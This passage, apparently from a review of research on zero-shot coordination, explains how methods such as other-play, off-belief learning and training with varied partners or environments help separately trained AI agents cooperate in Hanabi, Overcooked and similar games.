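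In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between different agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Having agents also predict which cards were playable raised the average to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Agents paired with copies of themselves scored close to 24 in every case.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with the published self-play agent. Teams kept their points even after a third mistake. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They made three mistakes in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The comparison is small, but both agents played the same 20 decks, and other-play scored higher on 15 of them.

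Relabelling cannot remove every private convention. An agent could still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because that rule stays the same however the colours are relabelled. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to symmetries that a program learns, including some that do more than change labels.

### Off-belief learning

Another way to stop private conventions is to limit what an agent infers from its partner's actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Alice and Bob share all payoffs, but only Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, which doesn't change the payoff. She can instead remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which subtracts 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob can guess the pet, which adds 10 if he is right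 and subtracts 10 if he is wrong, or take 0.5 instead.

Self-play agents learn a code for the light and get 10. But about half of them learn that "on" means dog and half that it means cat, so in separately trained pairs Bob is wrong about as often as he is right. *Off-belief learning* avoids the code as follows:

1. The developer picks a fixed starting policy, such as acting at random.
2. The agent learns what each observation would imply about the hidden facts if everyone had followed that policy so far.
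3. At every turn, it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under those inferences, assuming that from now on everyone will play the strategy it is learning.

If Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random, he learns nothing from it. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes 0.5 instead. Alice can work this out, so she compares 0.5 for using the light with 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, and any separately trained Bob guesses correctly.

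The separation of past and future matters here because, in ordinary level-k reasoning, a level-1 Alice assumes that Bob will act at random in the future too. Removing the barrier then looks like a waste to her, so she ends the game for a reward of 1.

Off-belief learning gives agents a belief about past actions that is usually false. This belief does little damage because it stops agents from drawing conclusions that depend on knowing their partner. Hu and colleagues prove that only one result is possible for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in choosing actions, so separate runs should produce matching agents. The starting policies can also differ, as long as each one ignores private information.

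The learned strategy can then serve as the starting policy for another round, and so on. At level 2, if a partner passes up an apparently good move, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. In the Hanabi results below, the colour-hinting program uses a convention unfamiliar to the others, and the human-imitating program learned from records of online games.

| Training method | With itself | With separate runs | With the colour-hinting program | With the human imitator |
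|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The self-play figures come from the 12 earlier agents, whose networks differed, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. Still, level 1 agents, which have no conventions, score almost 21. The best conventions therefore add only about 3 points, while mismatched conventions can lower the score by 20.

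More levels don't help with every partner. With a program that hints by number, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4. The other-play agents averaged 22.81 with that program, but the program was one of them.

Off-belief learning also has trouble when players move simultaneously. If two players must choose the same one of two identical levers, there is no past action to reinterpret, so the method becomes ordinary self-play. Pretending that one player moves first restores a single answer, but developers may have to agree on which player that is. The method also doesn't let agents adapt to each other during a game, as people do.

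Limited reasoning by itself has had mixed results in Hanabi. In 2020 Hu and colleagues tried level-k training, and agents from separate training runs scored no more than about 2.5 when they played together. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) later got competitive results by training all levels at the same time, so the earlier failure seems to have been partly due to implementation.

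### Training with varied partners

A developer can give an agent more kinds of partner instead of restricting its inferences. D. J. Strouse and colleagues introduced a popular version of this approach, called *fictitious co-play*, in 2021. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The developer trains several self-play agents from different random seeds and saves a copy of each at early, middle and late stages of training. A new agent then learns to cooperate with this fixed collection. Different seeds produce agents with different conventions, and the early copies are clumsy partners.

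The new agent no longer expects a copy of itself, but it still optimises against the belief that its partner will resemble one of the partners in the collection. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so every partner trained for the official reward makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. Training more partners from different random seeds would not help, because they would all make onion soup too.

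Training with a varied collection of partners can also lead an agent to choose what works on average instead of responding to its current partner. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) therefore have the agent infer its partner's intent and adjust its strategy. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) do something similar for partners who are sometimes out of sight, and their agent also estimates where its partner is.

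### New kitchens and new partners

Much of this research used Overcooked, which Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) conclude in *OvercookedV2* is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. They added situations to the agents' training that an unknown partner might create, and found that agents failed with new partners largely because they had not seen enough such situations. For example, a self-play agent may never have seen a dish left on the wrong counter, and may act badly when it does, whatever it believes about who left it there.

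Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely, partly because agents trained within a population had the same trouble, but they suggested training a single agent on many kitchens to test it. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) did this with self-play across a wide range of environments. An agent trained this way has to work in thousands of kitchens, so it can't rely on habits that suit only one. The agents cooperated with new partners, including people, in environments they had never seen, although each had practised only with itself.

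Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of new partners and new environments. In one of their tasks, two agents have to reach the same one of two goals. Agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved, even if they had practised with varied partners. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, these self-play agents scored about half as much as agents trained with many positions and many partners.

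Varied surroundings therefore don't always remove conventions. In Overcooked, too, some of Zhang and colleagues' self-play agents circulated clockwise and others anticlockwise after training on many kitchens. The researchers used such agents as partners to train a new one, which also learned to predict what would happen next. In games with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by five other methods, even though four of those agents had trained in those two kitchens and it had not.

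This agent also responded to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, apparently expecting help to fill it. With a less trained partner, it carried the onion to another pot so that at least one soup would get made. Its network held usable but only broad information about the partner's skill, and this information became more accurate during the game. Zhang and colleagues say performance is still limited by the variety of partners and environments in training.

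Mingu Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that adding training partners often fails to make agents reliable with new ones. They instead block off parts of the game during training to create unfamiliar situations. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, encourage agents to attend to the same prominent objects. This resembles Schelling's focal points, since two strangers may notice the same object without having learned a common code.

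### Agents from different developers

Separate runs of one program are only a rough substitute for agents built by separate teams. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how good a substitute they are by varying the technical details of other-play in a cooperative game called Yokai. They created 22 versions, discarded 11 whose agents played poorly even with themselves, and paired agents from the rest. Pairs from the same version but different seeds scored 4.89 on average, and pairs from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

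This suggests that developers who agree on a training method may not need to agree on every detail. But all the versions came from one research team and used the same basic learning algorithm and the same symmetries. Two companies with no agreement could use different algorithms and different symmetries.

Teams of language models from different developers resemble this experiment even less. The models may find it easier to coordinate because they learn from much of the same human writing. If two of them have to choose a meeting place in New York, both might choose Grand Central Station, whereas the lever game gives agents no meaningful names. But each developer trains its models further in its own way, so they could pick up different habits for dividing work or reporting that a task is finished.

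Researchers could adapt joint policy correlation by giving the same tasks to pairs of agents from one developer and pairs from two developers, then comparing their scores. The tasks would have to require partners to share a convention, since Lanctot and colleagues found almost no loss from pairing separately trained agents in games where each agent could manage by itself.

### Wrong beliefs or unfamiliar situations?

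An agent can fail with a new partner because it wrongly predicts what the partner will do, or because the partner has led it into a situation it never learned to handle. One could tell these causes apart by pausing a game that is going badly and replacing the partner with a copy of the agent. If the agent then does well, it could handle the situation and had mispredicted its partner. If it still does badly, the situation was part of the problem.

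The lever game is a clear case of wrong belief, since each player chooses only once and never enters an unfamiliar situation. So is the light, which Bob saw both on and off in training but now misreads. Wrong beliefs probably cause much of the loss in Hanabi too, because partners misread ordinary hints. The strong results of off-belief learning support this, since it works by changing how agents interpret actions. But misread hints can also lead to unusual positions, which may add to the loss.

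Gessler and colleagues' results suggest that agents in the original Overcooked do badly with new partners mainly because they end up in unfamiliar situations. That explanation doesn't fit one of Carroll and colleagues' experiments, which tested an agent that planned afresh at every step and so could handle any position. Its score still dropped sharply with a simulated human, largely because it expected its partner to move with perfect efficiency. It did much better when given the exact model of this simulated human, but got stuck in loops when given a slightly different model. Agents that had learned by practising with that same imperfect model did well, so careful planning can make an error in a belief more harmful.

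Laser tag is harder to classify because larger maps both hide more of what the other player is doing and allow more situations that a player has never seen. Lanctot and colleagues' mixtures would help with both problems.

Practice in more situations can prepare an agent for an unfamiliar kitchen, but the agent can't learn from it which of two equally good goals a stranger will choose. For that, the agents need a shared rule, an option that stands out, or a chance to watch each other before choosing. Gessler and colleagues' new version of Overcooked is meant to test this kind of coordination. Agents need more than training that covers every situation to do well in it, and some tasks require partners to work out a way of communicating as they play.

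### Partners with different aims

Nearly all these agents share one payoff with their partners, so their failures show that agents can lose most of the achievable payoff even when their interests are identical. But losses don't always grow as interests diverge. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game whichever equilibrium the opponent learned, so agents from separate runs can meet without this kind of loss. The difficult games are those in between, where agents need to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

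There is less evidence about partners whose goals differ. In laser tag, each player scores its own points, and separately trained players did much worse together, but the conflict is mild because a player who is tagged loses no points. Stastny and colleagues' agents are a closer example, since those that did worst together had learned different standards of fairness. On a smaller scale, an agent that assumes a common goal may mistake a different preference, such as wanting tomato soup, for incompetence.

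A partner with the same payoff also has no reason to mislead, so in the pet game Alice never wants Bob to misread the light. If she gained from his mistakes, a Bob trained by off-belief learning at level 1 would ignore a false signal, because he treats the light as random. But he would still expect her future actions to serve a shared goal. Hu and colleagues leave games where players have different goals to future work.

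The guarantee for other-play also depends on the agents sharing a common payoff. Two developers might each train an agent to seek the highest total payoff in the game of Chicken where both drivers get 3 if they swerve. If both agents learn always to swerve, either developer could get 5 instead of 3 by releasing an agent that dares.
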